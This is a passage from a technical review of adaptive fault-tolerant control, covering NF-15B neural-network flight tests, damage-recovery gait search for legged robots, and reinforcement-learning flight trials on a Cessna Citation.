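The pilots rated the aircraft on the 1-to-10 scale from *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969). An aircraft that the pilot cannot control during the task gets a 10. If the pilot can control it but adequate performance would take more effort than the pilot can tolerate, it gets 7 to 9. An aircraft that performs adequately but needs improvement gets 4 to 6, and one that is satisfactory as it is gets 1 to 3. A 7 means the pilot could not perform the task adequately but was not in danger of losing control.

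The table gives the ratings from Bosworth and Williams-Hayes. With the network on, Pilot B rated fine tracking separately for pitch and roll.

| Left stabilator | Pilot | Gross acquisition, network off | Gross acquisition, network on | Fine tracking, network off | Fine tracking, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | A | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Healthy | B | 3 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at trim | A | 6, later 3 | 3 | 5, later 3 | 3 |
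| Frozen at trim | B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| Frozen at −2° | A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Frozen at −2° | B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| Frozen at −4° | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Frozen at −4° | B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll |

The ratings show no consistent benefit. Pilot A's flight with the surface frozen at −2 degrees provides better evidence of an improvement in pitch. He found the aircraft less sluggish and could no longer feel the coupling between pitch and roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes checked this by putting the network's final weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft. The pitch response now peaked at nearly 3 radians per second, up from about 2.1, which a pilot feels as a quicker response. Near that frequency, the unwanted roll from a pitch command had fallen by about 30%. The response still did not match the reference model, possibly because one pitch weight had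 reached its limit.

Pilot B's ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and sustain the oscillation. The fault alone could cause this. With the surface frozen at trim and the network off, both pilots reported oscillation tendencies, and Pilot A called the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch" on his first attempt. For Pilot B, the network reduced the tendency in pitch but introduced one in roll.

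The network also had mixed results in a harder task, in which the pilots kept a gunsight on an F-18 in a 3 g turn. With the surface frozen at trim, Pilot A's rating for gross acquisition improved from 5 to 3. With it frozen at −2 degrees, Pilot B's pitch ratings worsened from 2 to 5 for gross acquisition and from 2.5 to 6 for fine tracking. Bomben and colleagues conclude that the network made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch, so the problem affected pitch as well as roll.

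These results were worse than those Burken and Williams-Hayes had found in simulation, where the network reduced both tracking error and coupling after control-surface faults.

### How two weights produced the roll oscillation

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll problem by changing one weight at a time in their model. In Pilot B's two bad cases, the roll response dropped off sharply for stick movements faster than 4 to 5 radians per second, which does not happen in a healthy aircraft.

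The main cause was WQ4, the pitch network's weight on the roll command. It had risen to 0.33 in the −2 degree case, and it cancelled some of the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled. Setting it to zero in the model made the roll response look normal again but brought back the unwanted pitching.

Changing WP1, the roll network's weight on the same command, worked better. In flight this weight had reached only −0.15. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes set it to its limit of −0.5 and left WQ4 unchanged, the model's roll response recovered with no apparent drawback. Pilot B's flight at −4 degrees supports this explanation, because WQ4 was fairly high there too, but WP1 offset it and he encountered no oscillation.

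WP1 hardly changed after the initial jolt from the fault because of its dead zone. The formation task consists mostly of pitch corrections, so roll errors were small and stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The pitch network had changed the way the aircraft rolled, but the roll network could not respond. The designers had included the dead zone to prevent unnecessary learning, but here it masked the error, much as saturation on the X-15 had masked the signal that should have lowered the gain.

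Smaller dead zones would have let WP1 adapt, but Bosworth and Williams-Hayes warn that the network must not become too sensitive. Error size is a poor guide to when the network should adapt, because a hard manoeuvre in a healthy aircraft can produce a large error that needs no adaptation, and a small error that keeps reversing may be an oscillation that the network should adapt to.

### The pilots adapted as well

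With the surface frozen at trim and the network off, Pilot A's ratings improved from 6 and 5 on the first flight to 3 and 3 on a later one, because he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. An equipment failure had ended the first flight before he could try the network. Bomben and colleagues compare his later ratings with the network on to those from the first flight and report a marked improvement, but his ratings on the later flight were the same with the network on or off.

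Cooper and Harper describe the pilot as "an adaptive controller" who can achieve much the same performance in very different aircraft by working harder. The F-15 pilots compensated partly without noticing, moving the stick diagonally to pitch the aircraft with the simulated jam without rolling it.

Practice makes the comparison hard to interpret. The pilots always flew the fault with the network off first, which should have favoured the network. They also became so good at flying the fault that they had little room for improvement. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly only the larger faults, so that they cannot practise on smaller ones. However, practice does not easily explain Pilot B's ratings of 7, because it should have made the later runs easier.

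The diagonal stick movements may also have affected what the network learned. When pitch and roll commands always change together, it is impossible to tell from the data which of them causes an error. The same problem arose in the scalar system when its action was always a fixed multiple of its state. WQ4 reached its three highest values in Pilot B's three flights, so the controller learned after a fault seems to have depended on the pilot as well as the damage.

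### A fault that made the aircraft less stable

The network did better with a different kind of fault. The NF-15B had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, which normally turned with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes flights in which engineers multiplied this response by a negative number, so the canards turned the wrong way and destabilised the aircraft.

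Bosworth measured how close the aircraft came to instability. At a multiplier of −1.5 with the network off, an 18% loss of gain in the pitch loop or an extra delay of 17 degrees (about a twentieth of an oscillation cycle) would have made it unstable. With the network on, these margins rose to 44% and 46 degrees. Bosworth calculated them from flight data and a model of the controller, and reported them before the pilots had finished the formation and tracking tasks at the stronger settings.

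The network probably worked better here because this fault mainly affected one axis and required a higher pitch gain, which the network readily provided. But it did not always stop adapting after that. Near the end of each test, the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. No F-15 could have kept up at high frequencies, but the network still adjusted its weights to reduce the resulting error. When the pilot repeated the exercise at −1.5, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed its reference model more closely but had less margin against oscillation at high frequencies.

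The network had no measure of the stability margin. According to Bosworth, it would respond only once oscillations began. He suggests including the margin in the adaptation, or letting the reference model change too, so that the controller does not push the damaged aircraft toward a response it cannot safely deliver.

### The redesigned network

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the choice of network inputs. The pitch and roll networks each had an input that included the output of the conventional feedback loop, which depends on the tracking error. The learning rule multiplies each input by a signal that depends on the same error. In the simplest case, this input and the signal are both proportional to the error e, so their product is proportional to e² and always has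 the same sign. The weight on that input then moves in the same direction whether the aircraft responds too much or too little.

In the F-15, that direction meant a higher gain. Signals between the network and the flight computer took four to five time steps, or 50 to 63 milliseconds, and a high gain combined with a delay tends to cause oscillation. The oscillation creates more error, which raises the gain further. The original design came with a proof that the errors and weights stay bounded, but this doesn't rule out a steady oscillation, which is also bounded.

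The designers had used weight limits and wide dead zones to contain this growth. Each weight had its own dead zone, so some weights could learn while others in the same axis could not. In the roll network, one dead zone blocked almost all of the error signal and another let almost all of it through.

The new network used the reference model's desired motion as an input instead of the feedback loop's output. Each axis had a single dead zone, which in roll ignored errors below 2 degrees per second. Learning slowed during large manoeuvres, when errors are a poor guide to the fault. Weights that no longer reduced the error gradually shrank. The engineers also changed the yaw controller to learn from the aircraft's sideways slip.

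Burken and colleagues compared the versions in flight, with the left stabilator frozen at trim while the pilot banked from side to side. The largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without a network and about the same or worse with the original network. The redesign halved it to 7. The average rating for fine tracking in formation was 4 without a network, 5 with the original and 3 with the redesign.

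The average pilot ratings are weaker evidence than the measured errors. Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009), in *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*, warn against averaging Cooper-Harper ratings because the steps between them may not be equal. The original network's rating of 5 matches the average of Pilot A's 3 and Pilot B's 7 for roll, which hides the fact that only one pilot had a serious problem. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data.

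The smaller roll error is good evidence that the redesign fixed a real defect. But the engineers knew this fault well from the earlier flights, so the result is much weaker evidence of how the new network would handle damage nobody had studied.

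## Walking robots that find a new gait after leg damage

A small walking robot can try experiments that would destroy an aircraft, because a failed gait often does no more than make it fall over. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used such experiments to let a six-legged robot recover from broken and missing legs in about a minute, without diagnosing the damage. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, tests one complete gait at a time, whereas the F-15's network kept adjusting its weights while the pilot flew. The robot picks a gait from a large set that engineers prepared in simulation, walks for five seconds and measures how far it got.

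Each gait is a fixed rhythm described by 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the joint movements. It does not react to the robot's state, so it is a much simpler policy than a neural network. The search for a new gait is still a form of reinforcement learning, with the distance walked as the reward.

### Building the map of gaits

Each of the 36 numbers can take 21 values, so more than 10⁴⁷ gaits are possible. To make the search manageable, Cully and colleagues described every gait by the fraction of time each of the six legs spends on the ground. Rounding these fractions to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait.

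An algorithm called MAP-Elites looks for the fastest gait of each type. It starts with random gaits, then repeatedly picks a stored one, changes some of its parameters and simulates the result on an undamaged robot. It keeps the new gait if it is the first of its type or faster than the stored gait of that type. After 40 million simulations, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the algorithm had stored about 13,000 gaits. In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022), Allard, Smith and colleagues calculate that the same work on a real robot would take 6.3 years of walking.

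Many of these gaits are useless to a healthy robot but can help a damaged one. If the middle left leg breaks, for example, the robot can use a gait in which that leg hardly touches the ground.

### How one disappointing trial changes the estimates

The search starts when performance drops by an amount that the user has set. The robot then needs to predict how each gait will work on its damaged body. For this it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait an estimate and a standard deviation, and assumes that similar gaits perform similarly. The model starts from the map's predictions and learns only how far reality departs from them. After one trial, the estimate for gait x is

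μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, x₁)·(y₁ − P(x₁))/1.001.

Here P is the distance predicted in simulation, x₁ is the gait the robot tried and y₁ is the distance it covered. The similarity k is 1 for identical gaits and falls towards 0 as the gaits become less alike. The 0.001 allows for measurement noise.

This example compares three gaits, using Cully and colleagues' settings for the hexapod and invented distances. Gait B differs from gait A by 0.25 in the fraction of time one leg touches the ground. Gait C differs from A by the maximum of 1 for one leg, so it always keeps on the ground a leg that A never puts down, or the reverse. The robot tries A first because A has the highest predicted distance, 1.80 m, but A covers only 0.60 m.

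| Gait | Predicted distance | Similarity to A | Estimate after the trial | Standard deviation after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.80 m | 1 | 0.60 m | 0.03 m |
| B | 1.70 m | 0.75 | 0.80 m | 0.66 m |
| C | 1.50 m | 0.06 | 1.42 m | 1.00 m |

The shortfall of 1.20 m lowers B's estimate by 0.90 m and C's by only 0.08 m. To choose the next gait, the robot adds 0.05 standard deviations to each estimate and picks the gait with the highest total. This addition slightly favors gaits with uncertain estimates. The robot now picks C, although B did better in simulation. In the full map, one trial noticeably changes the estimates of about 10% of the gaits.

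The search stops when the best distance measured so far reaches 90% of the highest estimate in the map. If C covers 1.20 m, no gait in this small map has a higher estimate, so the robot keeps C. If a fourth gait still had an estimate of 1.40 m, the threshold would be 1.26 m and the search would continue. Trials that fall short of their estimates lower the threshold, so the search can end with a slow gait if the estimates for the remaining gaits are little better. Cully and colleagues also capped the search at 20 trials, but only 2 of their 240 runs on the main map reached that limit.

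### Results on the physical robots

The table compares the new gaits with a standard hand-designed gait that always keeps three legs on the ground. Speeds for the new gaits are medians of 40 runs.

| Condition of the hexapod | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
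| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair of one leg tip | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

Across the four conditions with a shortened, unpowered or missing leg, the search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. The middle 90% of runs took between 24 and 134 seconds, so the paper's claim of "less than two minutes" holds for most runs but not all.

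The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it does not adapt, so a simulated comparison with other search methods is more informative. After 17 trials on robots with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 m/s. Picking gaits from the map at random and keeping the best reached 0.21 m/s, while a similar statistical search over the 36 raw numbers, without the map, reached only 0.04 m/s. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prepared map, and the Gaussian process makes the robot about a quarter faster than random picking does.

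Cully and colleagues also tested an eight-jointed robot arm that had to hold a ball over a bin. They damaged its joints in 14 ways and ran each case 15 times. The arm succeeded every time in 12 cases, but only 60% and 80% of the time in the other two. The map did not contain the arm positions that would have compensated for the damage in those two cases.

### Why the search needs no diagnosis

In the scalar system, a weak actuator and a less stable machine needed different gains, so the controller had to distinguish between them before it could choose a repair. The hexapod doesn't need to distinguish between faults because it tests possible repairs directly. If a motor dies or a leg is missing, gaits cover less ground than predicted, and the robot switches to gaits that do better.

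This works only if the map contains a suitable gait. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and Mouret (2016), in *Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery*, state the assumption that some gaits perform similarly on the intact and the damaged robot, typically those that do not rely on the broken part. This is plausible for a hexapod, which can walk without using all six legs. When Cully and colleagues removed the middle left leg, most of the gaits that were still fast seldom used that leg.

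The results changed little when the researchers described gaits by the body's orientation instead of leg contact, or by six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63, so the method does not seem to depend on guessing that the damage will be to a leg. The choice of training conditions may matter more. According to *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (2019), a badly chosen set of behaviours can hinder or prolong learning, as when a robot with gaits for flat ground has to climb stairs.

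A robot can also learn the map through real walking instead of in a simulator. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged robot learn a range of gaits in five hours of walking, then searched them in the same way after disabling joints or legs. In three of five physical damage tests, this robot outperformed one that had learned a single gait, though each test had only two runs. A single network produced all the gaits, and some relied on the same legs, so the robot was vulnerable when one of those legs failed.

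### The physical cost of trials

A trial can also make the damage worse. Cully and colleagues compared search methods in simulation partly because the physical tests "would have repeatedly worn out or broken the robot". Their algorithm had no way to avoid dangerous gaits. When the hexapod flipped over, its camera gave absurd distances, so the researchers scored readings below zero or above two metres as zero, the same as standing still.

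Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, measured how often trials were unsafe for a more fragile robot. They simulated the iCub, a humanoid that costs about €250,000, crawling with locked joints, and counted a trial as unsafe if the total contact force exceeded a limit. With the original method, a median of about 29 out of 30 trials were unsafe, as were most of the gaits it finally chose.

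The safer version predicts contact force as well as speed. It scores each gait by multiplying the expected gain in speed by the probability that the force stays within the limit. For example, an expected gain of 0.10 m/s with a 20% chance of being safe scores 0.02, which is lower than the 0.036 for a gain of 0.04 m/s with a 90% chance. The median number of unsafe trials fell below 10 for three kinds of damage and to 14 for the fourth. This is a large improvement, but the rule only lowers the scores of risky gaits without excluding them, and a single unsafe trial could still break the robot.

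Another precaution is to keep the old gait as a fallback. In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) tests this on simulated soft robots that have no prepared map and get nine trials each. Each robot ends up with the best gait it has measured, including the old one, and 69 of 75 robots improved even in the worse of their two damage cases. Because the score cannot go down even if the trials go badly, it does not measure any harm done during them. Zhang therefore also measured how much the chosen gaits stretched and compressed the body. Peak strain rose by only about 0.3 percentage points on average, but a rule that rejected any gait with more strain than the old one kept just 48.7% of the improvement. This rule applied to the final choice and did not reduce strain during the trials.

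The reported recovery times also leave out the time needed to reset the robot between trials. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and Mouret point out that Intelligent Trial and Error has to begin every trial from the same starting state. A trial on the hexapod took about 8 seconds, which covered preparing the robot, walking, settling and measuring the distance, but not turning the robot over or carrying it back to the start. The median recovery time of 66 seconds therefore applies to a robot with a helper. A robot alone in a collapsed building might flip over during a trial and be unable to start the next one.

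### Learning without returning to the start

*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) presents a method that lets a damaged robot learn while it walks to a series of targets, so nobody has to reset it between trials. The method runs MAP-Elites on a simulated intact robot and stores each three-second movement by where it takes the robot. It then uses Gaussian processes to learn how the damage changes these displacements and turns.

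Before each movement, a planner starts from the robot's actual position and simulates many sequences of movements, allowing for uncertainty in their outcomes. It gives 100 points for reaching the target and subtracts 1,000 for hitting an obstacle. The robot carries out only the first movement of the best plan, measures where it ended up, updates the Gaussian processes and plans again.

The robot no longer has to undo a failed movement, because the next plan starts from wherever the robot ended up. The movement may even become useful. For example, if a gait that used to go straight now veers left, the planner can use it for left turns.

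A physical hexapod missing its middle right leg needed a median of 13 movements per target in an open arena with learning, compared with 28 using the same planner without learning. With an obstacle in the middle of the arena, the medians were 18 and 25. There were five runs in each arena. In simulation, across three kinds of damage and two terrains, the robot recovered 52% to 80% of its original ability with learning and 38% to 68% without it, measured by the number of movements it needed.

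The robot still had to be given the locations of obstacles, and it relied on external cameras to track its position. Planning could take most of a minute per movement, so 13 movements might take ten minutes, of which only 39 seconds was walking. The method also assumes that the robot can stand still while it plans, which an aircraft cannot do.

Allard and colleagues later found that the success of Reset-free Trial-and-Error depended heavily on which set of movements the robot had learned. They repeated the maze test with four independently trained sets, again using a hexapod missing its middle right leg. The method needed a median of 28 movements with one set but more than 50 with the other three, partly because the robot struggled to turn left. Their own version, which can make the same movement with different combinations of legs, needed 26 overall. In simulation, robots occasionally flipped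 onto their backs or stalled in a corner, and the researchers counted a run as a failure if the robot had not finished within 80 movements. Removing the reset does not make such falls less likely, but it means they count against the robot's performance.

### Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery

A gait that works for a few seconds may not keep working, so Kim (2026) simulated gaits over longer runs in advance and trained a model to predict how well each would last (*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*). After damage, the robot tries a gait for 0.75 seconds and continues for another 0.75 seconds if the gait looks viable. It then walks with the best gait so far until the next trial, without being returned to its starting position.

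Kim's method also subtracts a penalty for uncertain gaits, initially half a standard deviation, whereas Intelligent Trial and Error adds a bonus. Consider one gait with an estimated quality of 0.30 ± 0.05 and another with 0.35 ± 0.30. A bonus favours the second gait, but Kim's initial penalty favours the first, which scores 0.275 to the second's 0.20. Caution makes sense when the robot can't undo the result of a trial. In Kim's development tests, removing the penalty worsened both the final gait and the overall recovery, but the evidence that the long-run predictions helped was inconclusive.

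The main test covered 108 simulated tasks, split equally among leg amputations, fractures of the lower leg segment and locked joints. Kim rated walking from 0 to 1 by its speed, straightness, energy use and stability relative to an intact robot. One measure was the quality of a final three-second walk, and another averaged this with the quality of the trials to reflect the whole recovery. The baseline was a simpler search inspired by Intelligent Trial and Error, with 24 gaits instead of the original's 13,000, so the results do not show how the original method would have performed.

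| Kim's method compared with | Final quality | Quality over the whole recovery | Share of very poor final gaits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simpler search | +0.106 | +0.044 | −27.8 points |
| No adaptation | +0.086 | +0.009 (inconclusive) | −17.6 points |

The method did not clearly outperform no adaptation in quality over the whole recovery. With locked joints, its average was 0.035 lower than that of a robot that kept its old gait, although this difference was also inconclusive. The final gait was better by 0.098, but the old gait still worked fairly well with locked joints, so trying poor gaits during the search lost more performance. This matters for deciding when a robot should start searching, a threshold that Cully and colleagues left to the user.

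The scoring also favours stopping early. The whole-recovery measure averages eleven slots, and Kim fills any unused trial slots with the final gait's quality. If each trial scores 0.05 and the final gait scores 0.20, a robot that stops after one trial gets 0.19, while one that reaches the same gait after all ten trials gets 0.06. Kim's method could stop early, but the simpler search could not. In 50 of the 72 amputation and fracture tasks, Kim's method stopped after its first trial, so much of its advantage there probably came from a good first guess.

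That guess used information that a robot with an unanticipated fault would not have. Kim trained the prediction model on simulated robots with the same three kinds of damage, and the model receives a description of the damage, including which leg is affected. The simpler search gets no such description. The legs damaged in the test had stayed intact during training, but the model treats damage on one side as a mirror image of damage on the other, so these cases were not entirely new to it.

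## Reinforcement learning in flight on a Cessna Citation

In November 2022 and August 2023, engineers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology had a reinforcement-learning controller learn to control a Cessna Citation II business jet in flight. The controller began every trial with no model of the aircraft and no earlier training. After 20 to 25 seconds of test movements, it took over either pitch or roll and tried to follow a commanded rate of rotation. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) write that they believe this was the first such flight on an aircraft certified under CS-25, the category for large aeroplanes.

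The Citation had to stay close to level flight throughout, so it could not test bad actions the way the hexapod tested bad gaits. Its controller instead learned a model from every sensor reading and used that model to compute its actions, a method called incremental approximate dynamic programming (iADP).

### Learning a local model

An aircraft's behaviour is nonlinear, but over a thousandth of a second a straight-line approximation is good enough. iADP therefore models only the changes from one time step to the next:

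Δx(t+1) = FΔx(t) + GΔu(t)

Here Δx and Δu are the latest changes in the aircraft's state and in the position of its control surfaces. F describes how a change in state carries over to the next step, and G is the control effectiveness. For pitch, the state contains the pitch rate and angle of attack, and the input is the elevator. For roll, the state contains the roll rate, yaw rate and sideslip angle, and the inputs are the ailerons and rudder. In the scalar system from the first section, F is 1.1 and G is b. Constant sensor errors largely cancel because the model uses only differences.

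The controller estimates F and G by recursive least squares, which corrects a running estimate after every measurement. Let θ hold the unknown entries of F and G for one state variable, and let w hold the latest changes in state and input. The model predicts the next change as wᵀθ, with prediction error ε. The update is

θ ← θ + Kε, where K = Φw/(λ + wᵀΦw)

Φ ← (Φ − KwᵀΦ)/λ

The matrix Φ represents the uncertainty of the estimate. It starts large, so the first measurements change θ a lot, and it shrinks as measurements accumulate. A measurement n steps old has a weight of λⁿ, where the forgetting factor λ is slightly below 1.

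*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists a forgetting factor of 0.99593 for pitch. At the flight computer's 1,000 updates a second, a measurement from one second ago has 1.7% of the weight of a new one. This largely solves the problem of stale data. If b drops from 1 to 0.1 and the actions stay similar in size, the estimate of b falls to 0.42 after a quarter of a second and to 0.115 after one second.

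A short memory also has drawbacks. With this forgetting factor, all past data together carry about as much information as 490 equally weighted samples, however long the test movements last. If the aircraft and its controls stop moving, w is close to zero and each update only divides Φ by λ. Φ then grows about 60-fold in one second, so sensor noise can change the estimate a lot.

### From the model to an action

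iADP scores each step with a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed:

c = Q(y − y_ref)² + Ru²

The first term penalizes the difference between the measured and commanded rotation rates, and the second penalizes control effort. The cost-to-go is the current cost plus all future costs, with later ones discounted by γ per step. A critic network would normally estimate it, but iADP assumes that it has the simple form xᵀPx, so the controller only has to find the numbers in the matrix P. They should satisfy the Bellman equation, which equates the cost-to-go now with the cost of this step plus the discounted cost-to-go from the next state:

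xᵀ(t)Px(t) = c(t) + γxᵀ(t+1)Px(t+1)

The controller predicts the next state with its local model and fits P to a window of recent data.

For the healthy scalar system with no discounting, P is 2.22. Starting from x = 1, the first step has a cost of 1.67 and leaves x = 0.5. The remaining cost from there is 2.22 × 0.25 = 0.56, for a total of 2.22. If b falls to 0.3, the same action leaves x = 0.92, and the right-hand side becomes 3.55. The controller therefore raises P to 3.55, then to 4.67 at the next update, and eventually to 10.9, the true cost of keeping the old policy on the damaged system.

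The controller then picks the change in action that minimizes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. For the scalar system this is

Δu = −[Ru + γbP(x + 1.1Δx)]/(R + γb²P),

where u is the previous action. With the healthy values, the new action u + Δu comes to exactly −0.6x, the best policy from the first section.

Konatala and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.4, so a cost five steps ahead counts for about 1% of its value. The cost-to-go is formally a sum over an infinite future, but in practice it depends almost entirely on the next few steps. This heavy discounting limits the damage from errors in the local model.

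Konatala and colleagues call the method model-free because nobody has to supply a model, but the method builds one itself. The F-15's network instead adjusted its weights directly in response to the tracking error. The estimate of G also partly diagnoses the fault, since it indicates how much effectiveness the controls have lost, but not what broke.

### Sequential and continuous learning

The engineers tried two ways to organize the learning. In sequential learning, the controller first learns the model (F and G), then the cost-to-go (P), and then flies with both fixed. In the first successful trial, the elevator followed a standard test pattern for the first 20 seconds. This pattern, called a 3-2-1-1, steps in alternating directions for three, two, one and one units of time. The controller then froze F and G. For the next 40 seconds it flew the aircraft and collected data, updating P only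 in the last five seconds. It then froze P and followed a pitch-rate command for another 40 seconds.

Continuous learning starts with the same kind of test movements, but afterwards the controller keeps updating the model, the cost-to-go and the policy until the trial ends. It calculates P only 20 times a second because of the computing load. Both approaches use a small sinusoidal movement of the control surfaces for excitation.

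The table shows the results of the 21 trials.

| Learning | Axis | Trials | Met the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Pitch | 7 | 5 |
| Sequential | Roll | 3 | 0 |
| Continuous | Pitch | 3 | 3 |
| Continuous | Roll | 8 | 8 |

Continuous learning met the specification in all 11 trials, and sequential learning met it in 5 of 10. However, the sequential trials all came first, and the engineers used them to find suitable test movements and durations. This experience probably contributed to the later success of continuous learning.

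The criteria for success were also loose enough that two trials with an oscillating response counted as successes. The engineers wrote requirements for overshoot, response time and steady-state error but did not test the controller against them.

Roll was harder because the Citation has a slightly unstable spiral mode, meaning that it slowly drifts away from level flight if left alone. In the first roll trials, the 3-2-1-1 pattern pushed the aircraft further one way than the other, and it left level flight before the controller's parameters had settled. The engineers switched to doublets, which are equal movements in both directions, and shortened the learning phases. The aircraft then stayed level during the test movements, but the controller froze P before P had settled, and the aircraft drifted away again.

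Choosing when to freeze the parameters was therefore a problem in itself. Continuous learning removed that problem but did not make the model consistently accurate. In one successful roll trial, the prediction error for some states started to grow after 30 seconds, although the aircraft still followed its commands well.

### How a wrong sign reverses the controls

In two of the failed pitch trials, the controller moved the elevator the wrong way and took the aircraft into what Konatala and colleagues call an "off-nominal flight condition". In the flight data, the entries of G had the wrong sign. They had drifted after the 3-2-1-1 pattern, and the controller had then frozen them. P was also wrong because it no longer guaranteed a positive cost-to-go, and the true cost, a sum of squares, cannot be negative.

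In the scalar system, if the controller estimates b as −1 when it is really 1, the best policy for that estimate is u = +0.6x. On the real machine this gives a factor of 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, so a deviation grows 14-fold in five steps, compared with 1.6-fold under no control. A wrong-signed estimate closer to zero does even more harm. For an estimate of b = −0.1, the best policy is u = +2.12x, which gives a factor of 3.22 on the healthy machine.

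Konatala and colleagues suspect noise and delays in the sensors. The controls and the aircraft barely move in a thousandth of a second, so noise can easily hide the change. If the changes in input are a twentieth the size of the noise, and the noise is independent and Gaussian, the forgetting factor above gives the estimated b a standard error of 0.90. The estimate then has the wrong sign 13% of the time when b is 1 and 37% when b is 0.3. A fault that weakens the controls therefore makes a sign error more likely.

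Sensor delays can also cause errors in the model. The Citation's gyroscope readings arrive about 15 milliseconds late, and readings from the vanes that measure airflow angles arrive about 100 milliseconds late. These delays correspond to 15 and 100 steps of the model, so it may pair an elevator movement with the aircraft's response to an earlier one. The engineers could not check this properly in simulation because they had no accurate sensor models.

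The short memory may also have contributed, if the 2022 flights used a forgetting factor close to the published one. The estimate would then have depended mainly on the last second of data before it was frozen, when the elevator may hardly have been moving.

With continuous learning, the controller can correct an estimate of G that has the wrong sign. As the deviation grows, the controller takes larger actions, whose true effect is easier to measure. The estimates of G still varied widely in the continuous trials, but the controller kept the aircraft under control. However, the correction is not guaranteed to come in time, and an aircraft with little margin left might not survive even a brief reversal.

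Konatala and colleagues suggest either running the model at a lower rate, so that each change is larger relative to the noise, or penalizing estimates with an impossible sign. They count iADP's ability to cope with reversed sensor signals as an advantage, and in principle it could also learn that a fault has reversed a control. The second remedy would remove that last ability, because it rules out one sign in advance. Crossed controls are rare, so the ability is probably worth giving up in an airliner, but the controller would then rely on an assumption about the fault.

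### Changing the flaps and landing gear

To test adaptation, the engineers compared roll control with the aircraft in its normal configuration, with the landing gear down, and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees, keeping the controller's settings the same. The controller met the specification each time, although the response oscillated slightly with the flaps at 40 degrees. P differed most between the normal configuration and the one with fully extended flaps, which suggests that the controller had learned a different policy for each. The estimates of G varied too much for a clear comparison.

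The 21 trials did not reproduce the onset of a fault. No component failed, and the pilots changed the aircraft's configuration and trimmed it for steady flight before the engineers engaged the controller. According to *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, which Konatala, Milz and colleagues also published in 2024, the engineers reset every learned parameter between trials, so the controller learned each configuration from scratch. It never had to detect that a policy it had already learned no longer suited the aircraft.

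Starting from scratch also takes time that a damaged aircraft may not have. During the first 20 to 25 seconds, the controller moves the surfaces for an axis in a fixed pattern and does not correct the aircraft's motion in that axis. For comparison, the X-15 broke up 17 seconds after its final oscillation began.

Fifteen more trials in December 2023 came closer to a real fault, because in six of them the aircraft's configuration changed while the controller was learning. Konatala and colleagues report that the controller coped with the landing gear going down and up again and, in three trials, with the flaps going to 15 degrees and back. In one of the flap trials, the flaps moved after about 60 seconds, and the aircraft kept following its roll commands with no visible disturbance.

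The other two trials, in which the flaps continued to 40 degrees, both failed. On the same day, however, the controller had met the specification when it started learning with the flaps already at 40 degrees. Moving the flaps therefore seems to have been harder for the controller than the final setting, though two trials are little evidence. The elevator stayed at its trim position in the earlier roll trials, and if it did in December too, nothing would have countered the pitch change from the flaps. Konatala and colleagues cite one of the successful 15-degree trials to show that the controller meets the requirement to adapt to configuration changes. The two failures suggest that it meets this requirement only for modest changes.

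The controller started with an empty model and policy, but it still relied on some prior knowledge of the aircraft, because the engineers had tuned its forgetting factor, discount factor and cost weights on a detailed simulation of the Citation. A search program looked for the combination of model errors that made the controller perform worst, and the engineers then retuned it for that case. The search varied control effectiveness by at most 10%, far less than the faults in earlier sections did.

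### Safeguards on the ground and in flight

The Citation's yoke and pedals move its control surfaces through cables, and servo motors can drive the same cables through a clutch, so the pilots should be able to return to mechanical control if the experimental computer malfunctions. The pilots helped decide how much airspace the tests needed, and the technicians advised on the range of flight conditions the equipment was certified for.

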